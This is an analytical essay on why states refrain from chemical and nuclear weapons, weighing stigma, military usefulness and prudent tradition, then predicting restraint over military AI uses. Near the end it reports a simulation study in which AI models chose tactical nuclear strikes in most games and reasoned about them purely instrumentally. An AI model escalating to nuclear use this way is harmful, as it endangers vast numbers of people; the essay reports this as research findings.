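The critics' timing argument works well against the view that the 1997 treaty made chemical weapons rare, but less well against the view that an older stigma did, since the Geneva Protocol dates from 1925 and the use of gas between states was already rare soon afterwards. Four wars are also too few to confirm that military usefulness explains the pattern. The critics' more useful contribution may be their list of first uses of chemical weapons from 1900 to 2019, which includes civil wars. In that list, use never became rare, and most uses in the last eighty years were attacks on civilians. The historian Bret Devereaux likewise remarks in *Collections* (2020) that chemical weapons have never really gone away.

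### Why a mobile army gains little from gas

Gas works best on people who are close together, fixed in place and unprotected. Modern armies try to avoid all three conditions. Their units spread out and keep moving, because armies learned in the First World War how vulnerable massed troops are to artillery. Soldiers in vehicles breathe less of the outside air and can drive out of a contaminated area. Masks, detectors, protective suits and antidotes reduce casualties further, though masks and suits also slow the wearer down.

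Gas also causes problems for the attacker. Wind, rain, temperature, humidity and terrain all affect where it goes, and it may blow back towards the people who released it. An agent that lingers will also contaminate ground the attacker wants to advance across. Guided bombs have none of these drawbacks. For an army that can afford them, gas is a poor way to destroy a moving enemy, whatever anyone thinks of its morality.

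Gas is more useful against people who cannot move freely or who lack masks. Defenders on a static front stay in known positions, and civilians in a besieged town are trapped without protective equipment. The utility thesis therefore predicts that armies will use gas in trench warfare and against civilians, but rarely elsewhere.

The Iran-Iraq war fits the prediction well. The front stalemated, and Iran sent massed infantry, sometimes in bayonet charges, against machine guns and barbed wire. Iraq began using gas against Iran in 1983. Iran didn't use gas until 1987, and used much less of it, although its commanders faced the same trenches. Iran had less gas, which probably explains most of the difference, but its leaders also claimed religious objections, and we can't tell from utility alone how much those objections mattered.

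The Korean War doesn't fit this argument well. From mid-1951 the front hardly moved, and Chinese troops dug in deeply and attacked in large numbers. Gas should have tempted the United States in these conditions, and the contingency plan of May 1953 shows that American planners expected mustard gas to work. The United States never used it. Stigma or fear of what the Soviet Union might do could explain this, but a lack of suitable targets can't.

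### Syria and the difficulty of measuring usefulness

Civilians in Syria's civil war were unprotected against chemical weapons. Investigators have repeatedly confirmed that government forces used them there, and some non-state groups did as well, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. In 2018, Martin and two colleagues at King's, Geoffrey Chapman and Hassan Elbahtimy, examined two of the attacks, one with a nerve agent on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 and one with chlorine on the Hama plains in 2014. They asked what each attack achieved on the battlefield, how effectively it victimised civilians, and how other countries responded. They concluded that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a damaging reaction, so other states would probably not want to copy Syria.

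Kosal (2019), in *Article Review 114*, praises the work but notes that it doesn't explain why states have gone back to chemical weapons if utility determines their use and their utility is low. Her examples include two assassination plots: North Korea's killing of Kim Jong-nam with the nerve agent VX and Russia's use of a nerve agent in Britain. Perhaps these governments wanted to show what they could do, or to damage the international order. A state can still find a weapon useful for frightening people when it is no longer useful for defeating armies.

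A defender of the thesis can answer that the user's own estimate is what matters. The Syrian government may have thought gas was worth using, and it may have been right, since an essay in War on the Rocks describes the international punishment as minor. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, argues that chemical and biological agents have significant utility against insurgents, and that the record since the First World War contradicts the common view that they are useless. Scholars who take utility seriously therefore disagree about whether gas was useful in the very kind of war where governments keep using it. This is a real weakness in the thesis, because if analysts decide that a weapon was useful after seeing that someone used it, their judgment doesn't explain the choice to use it.

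### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test, because the front has been static for long periods and the tactical purpose of the gas is fairly clear. Reuters reported Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use riot-control agents to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them in the open (Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026)). American troops used the same chemical in much the same way in Vietnam. But the Chemical Weapons Convention now expressly forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare, and Russia is a party to it.

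Laboratory tests firmly establish that CS was present in samples from Ukraine, but not who put it there. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, has reported such findings three times. OPCW (2024) described a grenade and soil from a trench, which two laboratories tested independently. OPCW (2025) covered grenades collected from dugouts, and a June 2025 report added seven samples, including the remains of a drone (The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*).

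Ukraine's own investigation, published in November 2026, went further and concluded that on 20 September 2024 a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka. The OPCW judged that the Ukrainians had collected samples and preserved evidence to its standards, but it has not itself attributed the attacks to Russia (Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks*, 2026). Prosecutors in Kyiv also suspect a Russian regimental commander of ordering at least seven such attacks in the area. Russia has issued denials and counter-accusations, but in May 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers (University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*).

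The estimates of scale depend on Ukraine's own counts. In November 2024 its government had counted more than 4,600 cases of munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to UNN's *MFA calls on partners to take “decisive action” after OPCW report*. Meduza reported that two years later the count was about 14,000, and that troops had needed medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. Even if the true number is much lower, this would be routine use by a major army against another state's soldiers, a practice that many people thought was over because of the record since 1945.

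Most of this supports the utility thesis. Gas returned where the front stopped moving, and cheap drones removed one of its old defects, because they can drop a grenade into a particular trench with little concern for the wind. Martin wondered whether norms had mattered so little in Vietnam only because the norm against chemical weapons was still young. By the time of the war in Ukraine, the norm was old and explicit, but it seems to have barely restrained the use of tear gas.

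But the laboratories keep finding CS and not nerve agents, which would kill the men in the trench outright. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, which the Kremlin denied. Still, an army that cared only about killing people in trenches would presumably use something deadlier than a police chemical. Russia may lack usable stocks of anything stronger, since it declared its arsenal destroyed in 2017, or it may fear the Western response. Or the stigma may be pushing armies towards agents mild enough to excuse, much as it did in Vietnam.

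### Nuclear weapons as poor battlefield tools

For nuclear weapons, the thesis has to rely on calculations, because nobody has ever used one against an army in the field. Powell ordered one such study before the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqi army should have been close to an ideal target, since it was in open desert with few civilians nearby and had no nuclear weapons. Powell showed Cheney the result and then had it destroyed, but he recalled in his memoirs that seriously damaging just one spread-out armoured division would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

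This is mostly because blast weakens quickly with distance, tanks are hard to crush, and a division that spaces its vehicles widely forces the attacker to use many warheads, each against only a few vehicles. The JASON scientists had found the same problem in 1967 when they considered Southeast Asia, where enemy units were so small, scattered and mobile that a warhead would hit very little. In both wars the enemy had already dispersed to survive conventional bombing, which also gave it some protection against nuclear bombing.

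These two studies are the best evidence that nuclear restraint had a practical basis, but both came from people who already opposed nuclear use. The targets also matter, because the ports, bridges and airfields that Tannenwald had in mind for Vietnam can't disperse. Nuclear weapons seem to have been ineffective against guerrillas and tanks but were probably good at destroying infrastructure. Conventional bombers could also destroy infrastructure, but more slowly and with more losses.

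The political scientist John Mueller is more sceptical than either study. He has argued since the 1980s that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace between the great powers, which had learned enough from the Second World War not to want another. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he also doubts that the weapons have had much military value. If Mueller is right, generals had little use for nuclear weapons, and the eighty years of non-use that scholars have built a large theory to explain are not much of a puzzle.

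It is hard to agree with him entirely. Eisenhower, an experienced general, kept insisting that nuclear weapons were cost-effective, and NATO planned for decades to use them against a Soviet invasion. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* nearly reverses Royse's rule, observing that many of the most powerful weapons in the American arsenal are the least politically usable. A utility theorist can fairly reply that a powerful weapon isn't necessarily a useful one. But nuclear weapons are effective at destroying cities, and in 1945 American leaders thought destroying cities was useful. If their successors stopped thinking so, it was because their idea of what a war is for had changed, not because the weapon had become less effective. Moral beliefs may well have helped to change that idea.

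### Who decides what is useful

The main reply to the utility thesis is that usefulness is not a fixed property that a general can simply measure. Martin concedes much of this. She accepts that people debated and socially negotiated tactical effectiveness in Vietnam, as they did with herbicides. Some officials thought clearing roadsides would prevent ambushes. Others pointed out that trunks and branches still gave cover, and Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, suggested that a clear line of sight helps the attacker as much as the defender. Trials did not settle the question. Spraying continued because commanders in the field kept asking for it, and anyone who said it didn't work had to prove it.

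The burden of proof was even lighter for tear gas. American troops already carried it for riot control, so no president asked for the kind of evaluation that Kennedy had demanded for herbicides. Tear gas was presumed useful because it was already considered legitimate. Stigma can likewise make a weapon less useful, because officers don't train with it and engineers don't improve it. Price and Tannenwald give roughly this explanation for the lack of preparation for gas warfare in the Second World War.

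Forecasts of usefulness have a poor record as well. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 thought the matter unimportant, sixteen years before the gas attacks at Ypres. In the 1930s many people expected the next war to open with gas bombing, and Britain handed out tens of millions of masks for attacks that never came. The intended uses of gas also changed over time. *Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* lists doctrines ranging from breaking through trenches in the First World War to scorched earth and the rapid elimination of threats later on. A state deciding whether to give up a weapon early must therefore guess its value, and the guess will depend partly on how much the state has already invested.

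Usefulness still depends on facts that norms don't change. A mask stops gas whatever the wearer's government thinks of the Geneva Protocol, and the warheads JASON studied would have had no division to hit in the jungle, however much was invested in them. Norms probably have the most influence where the evidence is thin or where years of development could still improve the weapon, and much less over whether an existing weapon has worked on a given day.

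The clearest evidence would come from cases in which either a weapon's usefulness or the stigma against it changes while the other stays the same. The political scientist Charlotte Grech-Madin thinks she has found one in attacks on water supplies. Both sides routinely carried out such attacks in the Second World War, and the British raid on the German dams, with a bomb built for the purpose, killed 1,600 civilians. The World (2021) summarises her argument that a taboo then grew out of a moral response led by human rights advocates, although the tactic had not become less useful. In Ukraine, by contrast, the treaty stayed the same while trenches and cheap drones made tear gas more useful, and soldiers apparently went back to using it.

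## The case for a prudent tradition of restraint

A government can leave a weapon unused because of what would happen afterwards, even if it finds the weapon useful and has no moral objection to it. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explains nuclear restraint mainly by such consequences, drawing on the history of eight nuclear powers.

Paul starts from the fact that nuclear weapons do terrible damage very quickly, and the attacker can't be sure of confining it to the enemy. Fallout may drift over neutral countries or even allies, so many governments besides the victim's have reason to object. The attacker would therefore lose reputation, by which Paul mostly means the esteem of other states. (Deterrence theorists usually mean a reputation for carrying out threats, which a nuclear attack might well improve.) The prospect of this loss may lead leaders to deter themselves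 even when the enemy cannot retaliate.

When leaders repeatedly hold back, other people come to expect restraint. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, borrows Thomas Schelling's phrase for this, "a jointly recognized expectation" that states may not use nuclear weapons even where they would gain from it. Breaking that expectation with a nuclear attack might force a non-nuclear enemy to give in, but it would also give other nuclear states an argument for doing the same and non-nuclear states a reason to build the bomb.

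A nuclear state's enemies can also come to rely on the expectation that it will not use its nuclear weapons. Paul counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states up to 1991, and the non-nuclear side started five of them. Before invading the Falklands in 1982, the Argentine junta considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons and decided it would not, partly because doing so would anger the world. In 1973, Egypt's leaders likewise expected that Israel would not use its nuclear weapons in a war over the occupied Sinai.

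These cases show that the attackers counted on restraint, but they are weaker evidence about what caused it. Egypt was confident mainly because its aims were limited and it did not threaten Israel's heartland. Argentina hardly expected Britain to fight at all. Israel also reportedly put its nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 war, so Egypt may have taken a larger risk than it thought.

### Truman's remark on Korea

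On 30 November 1950, with UN forces retreating from a large Chinese attack in Korea, a reporter asked President Truman whether the steps he was prepared to take included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," Truman replied, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1950). He said that using the bomb had always been under active consideration, though he didn't want to see it used on innocent men, women and children. He added that the military commander in the field would have charge of the weapons.

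By law only the president could authorise a nuclear attack, and the White House said so in a statement later that day. A newspaper report from the time, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, attributes the statement to Truman's foreign policy advisers, who feared people would think the atomic bombing of China was imminent.

The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington anyway. He arrived on 4 December and had met Truman six times by the 8th, according to their joint statement, also at the Truman Library (1950). Truman told him privately that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. According to the American diplomat Philip Jessup's record, Attlee then asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down made it no better.

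Even the spoken promise soon weakened. On the last day Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Attlee that the communiqué should not commit the United States to advance consultation. University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950* describes how the difference between "inform" and "consult" then became a dispute that also drew in Canada.

The episode fits Paul's account fairly well. The United States was fighting in the UN's name and needed its allies, and a few careless answers from Truman alarmed Attlee enough that he crossed the Atlantic. An actual attack would presumably have done far more harm to its alliances. But Truman reassured Attlee without giving up the option, and he had told the reporters that the bomb was "one of our weapons". People don't usually talk that way about something taboo. In April 1949 he had said publicly that he would not hesitate to decide to use it again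 if the welfare of the United States and the world's democracies required it, according to a staff study reproduced in The President and the Bomb (1952).

Paul Nitze, a senior State Department planner, had foreseen the reputational cost before the press conference. On 4 November he wrote that a bomb used only on military targets could be effective and would do minimal civilian damage, but he advised against it because of "world-wide repercussions" that could leave the United States in "a disadvantageous moral position". Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, treats this as a judgment about material and reputational interests, while Tannenwald reads State Department papers of the period as signs that the bomb already had a special, horrifying status. Both readings seem possible, since Nitze was worried about America's standing, which was at risk only because other people thought the bomb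 was wrong.

A fear of precedent is harder to find in the Korean War. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) did not recall Americans worrying much about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. He misremembered Attlee's visit as coming before the Inchon landing of September 1950, but he was probably right on this point, since there was hardly a tradition to protect only five years after Nagasaki.

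By September 1964 there was a tradition of restraint. President Johnson said that month that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took him to mean that the United States had spent those years building an investment in non-use, which a single nuclear attack could destroy. If that reading is right, concern for reputation came first, and fear of setting a precedent grew later.

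Some of the best evidence that officials believed precedent mattered comes from people who wanted to set one. In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy suggests they also hoped to make the bomb internationally acceptable. They evidently thought one use would make the next easier.

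### A line that adversaries can hold without agreement

Two enemies who want to keep a war limited usually have to find the limit without discussing it. If both were willing to tolerate small nuclear weapons, they would have to guess the same maximum size and judge the size of each explosion in the middle of a battle. Five kilotons is no more natural a limit than six. "No nuclear weapons" is much easier to guess and to check, and neither side has to trust the other's morals.

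Schelling thinks the line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held for roughly this reason, even though by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. He points out that "conventional" can mean either ordinary or based on a convention. In the second sense, nuclear weapons are separate from others largely because everyone treats them as separate.

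States have observed other limits of this kind. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids came from North Korea. So Chinese pilots who took off in Manchuria briefly touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. A similar limit applied to gas in the Second World War. As far as anyone knows, Eisenhower never proposed using a little gas against purely military targets when he commanded the Allied armies in Europe, though he later compared nuclear weapons to bullets.

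A simple line has to exclude even the exceptions that look sensible. The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents argued in the early 1960s, and again under President Carter, that because it was milder, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use another nuclear weapon. This would start to blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling thought the argument was surely valid, "whether or not it deserved to be decisive".

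He also offers some evidence that the Soviet Union observed the line while denying that it existed. Throughout the 1960s the official Soviet position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. Yet the Soviets spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there, which would have been useless in a war certain to go nuclear. This spending is better evidence of Soviet thinking than the official position is, though the air force might also have wanted such aircraft for wars elsewhere.

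Scholars disagree about whether codifying the tradition of nuclear non-use would strengthen it. Schelling told Pauly in 2010 that it would make the tradition "lawyers' business", with endless argument over wording. But Irving Lewis (2010), in *Review of The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that people will keep doubting the tradition until it becomes a binding legal rule. Lewis notes that non-nuclear states have kept asking for legal guarantees against nuclear attack, and that the recognised nuclear powers other than China have refused. The non-nuclear states would have little reason to ask if they believed that a nuclear attack on them was unthinkable.

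### An illustration of when restraint pays

A small model shows what a prudent state would have to weigh. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let g be the gain from using the weapon once, and p the precedent effect, here the added probability that general restraint collapses as a result. If restraint collapses, the state loses L in every later period. It gives the next period a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient government. The losses then add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which equals δL/(1−δ). The state abstains if

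g < p·δL/(1−δ)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and L = 4, the loss from a certain collapse would be 36, so the expected loss from a one-in-two chance of collapse is 18. The state therefore gives up a one-time gain of 10. But if the weapon would bring a gain of only 3 in this period and every later one, those gains are together worth 3/(1−0.9), or 30, and the state uses the weapon.

Patience protects restraint much better against a rare temptation than against a constant one. If δ rises to 0.99, the largest one-time gain the state will forgo rises from 18 to 198. For a recurring gain, the limit rises only from 1.8 to 1.98 per period, because a patient government also puts more weight on the future gains. A tradition of restraint should therefore hold fairly well if the temptation is a besieged garrison once a decade, but badly if the weapon would help every week.

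Desperation has the opposite effect to patience. A government that expects to fall if it loses the war may care little about later periods, and with δ at 0.5 it would give up a gain of at most 2. Paul similarly thinks that nuclear use becomes possible when a state is losing a large part of its territory. A prudent state also has no restraint left to protect if other states already use the weapon freely, since p is then close to zero and one more attack would not change anyone's expectations.

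The model leaves out the immediate loss of esteem, which would add to the right-hand side and seems to have mattered more than precedent in 1950. It also treats collapse as complete and permanent. Leaders can only guess p, the hardest quantity to estimate, and a leader who badly wants to use a weapon will probably guess low.

### What would follow a breach

Tradition and taboo produce much the same behaviour until someone breaks the rule by using the weapon. Under a taboo, the breach should cause revulsion, and other states should hold back at least as firmly as before. Under a tradition, other states should start using the weapon too, because the breach has destroyed much of what their restraint was protecting.

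Schelling thought that if Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea, or Nixon had used them in Vietnam, the horror of Hiroshima might have repeated itself and the "curse" might have come back heavier. But the weapons might instead have proved effective, perhaps even seeming to save lives, and Israel might then not have resisted using them against the Egyptian bridgeheads at the Suez Canal in 1973. Schelling said we do not know which would have happened, though he thought much might have depended on how carefully the first user kept to military targets.

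This test is most informative when the breach succeeded militarily and went more or less unpunished. Paul expects a breach to undermine restraint if the offender suffers no adverse consequences, so even purely prudent states should keep holding back after a heavily punished breach. They would also have no reason to copy an attack that failed militarily.

No nuclear case meets that description. Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine are not a breach, as the political scientist Lauren Sukin points out in World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo*. Italy's gas attacks on Ethiopia come closer, since Italy won that war and escaped serious punishment. Armies in Europe did not follow Italy's example, which favours a taboo, but they also had to fear retaliation in kind.

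The two sides also disagree about nuclear weapons less sharply than the test requires. Tannenwald doubts that the nuclear taboo would survive a breach, so if other states imitated a nuclear attack, that would not clearly refute her. Without a real breach, researchers can only ask people about hypothetical ones, as some survey experiments on precedent do.

### How far Paul and Tannenwald disagree

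In *Taboo or tradition?*, his response to Tannenwald's book, Paul praises her case studies but calls it "far-fetched" to attribute non-use largely to a taboo. He argues that a taboo by its nature forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances and have considered it in many crises. Lynn Eden raised a related point in *The Contingent Taboo*, part of a symposium on the same book. In Goddard and Larkin's summary, arguments over whether the weapons could and should be used recurred in American strategic discussion during both the Korean and Vietnam wars.

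Paul's point about strategies is the weaker part of his objection, because a government that wants to deter an attack has to plan for nuclear use and sound willing, whatever its leaders privately intend. Evidence that leaders considered using nuclear weapons during crises is much harder to reconcile with a taboo, at least for the 1950s.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Tannenwald argues that nuclear uses which some American officials once found plausible, such as battlefield strikes in limited wars, have become "practically unthinkable". But she also defines the taboo as "a de facto non-use norm with a strong moral component" and accepts that it is not universal, which makes it much milder than an unconditional prohibition. Paul himself used the word "taboo" in 1995, in what he called a figurative and loose sense. Tannenwald reviewed his book favorably in *Political Science Quarterly*,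 calling it an "accessible, sensible, and useful contribution".

The two accounts still differ on how easily restraint could end. Paul thinks a tradition can change under enough pressure. In 2010 he was worried because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened their conditions for nuclear use to include prevention and pre-emption against hostile states and terrorist groups. If restraint rests on shared expectations, announcements like these can damage it before anyone fires a weapon. A deeply moral taboo should be less sensitive to changes in official doctrine, though probably not wholly immune.

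### The mechanisms behind the two labels

Goddard and Larkin argue that the labels "rational" and "moral" each hide distinct mechanisms. Among the rational explanations, they distinguish leaders who hold back because nuclear retaliation would be catastrophic from leaders who hold back because they believe the enemy would carry it out. The two reasons often go together, but a catastrophic threat may be hard to believe, as critics said of Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation.

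Someone may object on moral grounds to nuclear weapons as such, or only to the number of civilians they kill. Goddard and Larkin add a process they call contestation, in which people argue over which norm applies and try to build coalitions around their answer. On this view, people can reinterpret a norm or set it against another one, so norms are not only external constraints.

The distinctions matter most when the technology changes. An American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons.

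| Mechanism | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons on nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | More likely, because each side expects less damage |
| Credibility of threats | Less likely, because the threats are easier to believe |
| Taboo on all nuclear weapons | No change |
| Protection of civilians | More likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Contestation | Either, depending on who wins the argument |

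A test that only compared "rational" with "moral" motives would therefore miss most of what matters here. People who contest a norm can also turn a campaign's arguments against it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons condemns nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and an advocate of precise nuclear weapons can reply that those are not. If that reply persuades enough people, they might come to draw the important line between precise and imprecise weapons.

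Paul's tradition does not fit neatly into this scheme. Goddard and Larkin count fear of precedent among the rational motives, but they discuss reputation under the taboo, because the expected backlash depends on the same bright line. They leave open whether a tradition is a rational mechanism.

They also don't say what a tradition would imply for precise weapons, but one can work it out from Paul and Schelling. A state should lose less esteem for using a weapon with less terrible effects, which weakens the first step in Paul's chain and makes use more tempting. The precedent would be just as bad, because even a 0.3-kiloton explosion is nuclear.

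## What each account predicts for AI

The three accounts are based on the history of gas, herbicides and nuclear bombs, so their predictions for AI have to be inferred. Those predictions also need to be about specific uses of AI, since an army might let software sort satellite photographs but refuse to let it launch missiles. Four uses are specific enough that a prediction about them could be proven wrong.

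In terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target by video link and software steers the drone into it over the last stretch, often after jamming has cut the link. The other three uses are autonomous weapons aimed at people, software that recommends targets to an officer, and AI systems that could order a nuclear strike without a human decision.

Armies have already begun to use some AI-enabled systems, so restraint would mean giving them up. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled military systems from public data for 2019 to 2024. It counts Israel's targeting system Lavender as deployed, along with Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly finds its own targets and crashes into them.

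### Gains that recur every day

A government has occasion to use a nuclear weapon perhaps once in a generation, but an army could use AI every day to guide drones that lose their links to heavy jamming at the front and to sort new images for targeting. If it renounces AI for these jobs, it gives up the gain each time. In the abstention model, patience helps sustain restraint a great deal when the temptation is large but comes only once, and hardly at all when it recurs.

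Frequent use also settles arguments about a weapon's usefulness. An army that flies thousands of guided drones soon learns how many hit, whereas generals could disagree for decades about what nuclear weapons would do to an armoured division. If an army holds back only because it doubts a weapon's usefulness, its restraint probably won't last long once the results are good.

Everyday military use of AI could either weaken or strengthen the stigma against it. Ingvild Bode, whose research features in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, studies norms that arise from military practice instead of law. Something that soldiers do every day may come to seem appropriate before anyone has debated it. But daily use also produces more accidents and victims, and campaigners against gas and nuclear weapons used both effectively in making their case.

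Launch authority is the exception among the four uses because its benefit, if any, would come in a single extreme crisis. In that respect, it is more like a nuclear weapon than a drone.

### The economic cost of giving AI up

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why competitors fail to cooperate, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on every one. The older weapons had only military value, and conventional arms could replace them for most purposes. The paper argues that AI also has economic value and has no substitute. Leading in AI also brings prestige, unlike leading in nerve gas, which would bring disgrace. A state that wanted to stop military AI would have to stop economic AI as well, which would severely damage its productivity.

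This is a strong argument against giving up AI altogether, but a much weaker one against giving up a single use of it. A piloted drone can replace an autonomous one with some loss, and a president can replace launch software with almost none. Keeping people in charge of the missiles doesn't reduce any factory's output. The paper's formal proof doesn't strengthen the argument against giving up a single use, because it assumes that pressing ahead is the better choice whatever the others do. The three accounts disagree about whether that is true of a particular weapon.

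Economic costs matter again when states try to check on one another. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats nuclear technology as fairly easy to separate into civilian and military parts. Vaynman and Volpe disagree, and their view is more persuasive because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. They argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

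Military uses of AI are hard to tell apart from civilian ones, and AI is likely to be nearly everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. A state that opened its targeting code to inspectors might expose other weapons or commercial secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, applies the same scheme and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

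Civilian interests can also work against military use. The chemical industry helped the ban on gas by exaggerating the danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments seeking a military advantage may restrict what AI researchers publish and where they travel. That risk gives civilian researchers their own reason to want limits on AI weapons.

### The predictions

Each cell gives a prediction, the reason for it and an observation that would count against the account.

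| Use | Moral stigma | Military utility | Prudent tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that guide themselves in the last stretch | No restraint, because a person picks the target and the strike looks like any other. Against: armies reject guidance that works because they think it wrong. | No restraint, because guidance keeps drones hitting targets despite jamming. Against: jammed armies leave cheap, reliable guidance unused. | No restraint, because the gain recurs and rivals use it anyway. Against: states hold back to avoid encouraging others. |
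| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Restraint, if people come to see machines that choose whom to kill as a separate category. Against: reliable versions spread and their users feel no need to hide or justify them. | Restraint only while the software is unreliable. Against: armies that need a version that works leave it unused, with no retaliation to fear. | Some early restraint, for fear of imitation, ending after open and unpunished use. Against: other states still hold back after such use. |
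| AI that recommends targets | No restraint on the software, because an officer decides, though hasty approval may acquire a stigma. Against: well-documented deaths after hasty approval cause no shame. | No restraint, because it speeds up work that armies do anyway. Against: armies drop accurate software without a military reason. | No restraint, because the gain recurs and outsiders can't see who abstains. Against: states give up accurate software to set an example. |
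| AI authority over nuclear launch | Strong restraint, because the nuclear taboo already exists. Against: leaders treat the matter as technical and delegate once error rates are low. | Restraint while an error would cost far more than the minutes saved. Against: a government that expects a strike on its leaders still refuses a system it trusts. | Strong restraint, because the gain is rare and imitation by rivals would be dangerous. Against: a state delegates in peacetime before any rival has. |

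All the accounts predict that terminal guidance will spread, so its spread will not be evidence for one over another. The stigma account's prediction is the least secure, because terminal guidance is so close to full autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes while operating. A stigma on autonomous weapons could spread to guided drones, much as the nuclear stigma Tannenwald describes came to cover even small nuclear weapons, but armies would then have to give up drones they use constantly.

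Autonomous weapons that target people are the best test because the accounts predict different outcomes for them. A stigma needs a recognisable category, and the existing definitions are poor. Critics say the American definition might cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition requires a system to expand its own abilities beyond what humans expected, which excludes most of what armies have now.

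On the utility account, restraint depends on how well AI weapons work. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) predicts that they will share the faults of self-driving cars, such as poor handling of uncertainty. If so, a sensible general would keep them away from friendly troops for now, whether or not anyone thought them immoral.

GIGA (2026) points out that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, emerge from civilian AI. Armed groups could therefore easily copy a state that used them first, which raises a prudent state's possible loss from first use. But these groups might build the weapons anyway, in which case one state's abstention would change very little.

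The stigma account could be right about hasty approval of the targets that software recommends, yet predict little about use of the software itself. Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether an approval was hasty, because an officer who studies a target for an hour leaves much the same record as one who glances at it.

All three accounts predict human control over nuclear launch, so its survival is weak evidence for any of them. But they give different reasons for it, and so differ on how it might end. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies uses for AI in planning and predictive maintenance but recommends preserving human judgement in critical decisions. A utility theorist could agree, since software may help a great deal with maintaining a missile but very little with deciding whether to fire it.

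If the taboo account is right and human revulsion has been holding leaders back from using nuclear weapons, handing the decision to AI might remove that restraint. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use, and the AI models mostly discussed it in purely instrumental terms. One model, GPT-5.2, tried to confine its strikes to military targets but never expressed horror. A simulation can't establish what a system would do with real missiles.

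### Where the accounts really part

Two armies might refuse an autonomous weapon today, one because it thinks the weapon is wrong and the other because it expects the weapon to hit its own soldiers. If the software were fixed, only the first would still refuse. Opposition that continues despite good evidence that the weapon is effective therefore counts against the utility account, while opposition that fades counts against the stigma account.

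Much of the current criticism doesn't show which of the two motives is at work, because it concerns errors, such as a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Surveys can vary the motives independently. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found in *Too brutal for war* that the type of weapon swayed Americans even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. The six types they tested did not include autonomous weapons.

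A weapon can also become more tempting because its owner feels threatened, even if the weapon itself hasn't improved. The utility account predicts that a ban will fail when perceived need rises, and the tradition account predicts the same once the gain exceeds the expected harm from the precedent. Someone who holds a taboo may also break it to save lives, so a breach by a desperate government is weak evidence against stigma. The evidence would be stronger if a state abandoned a ban in peacetime, with little visible reluctance, merely because a neighbour had begun to look dangerous.

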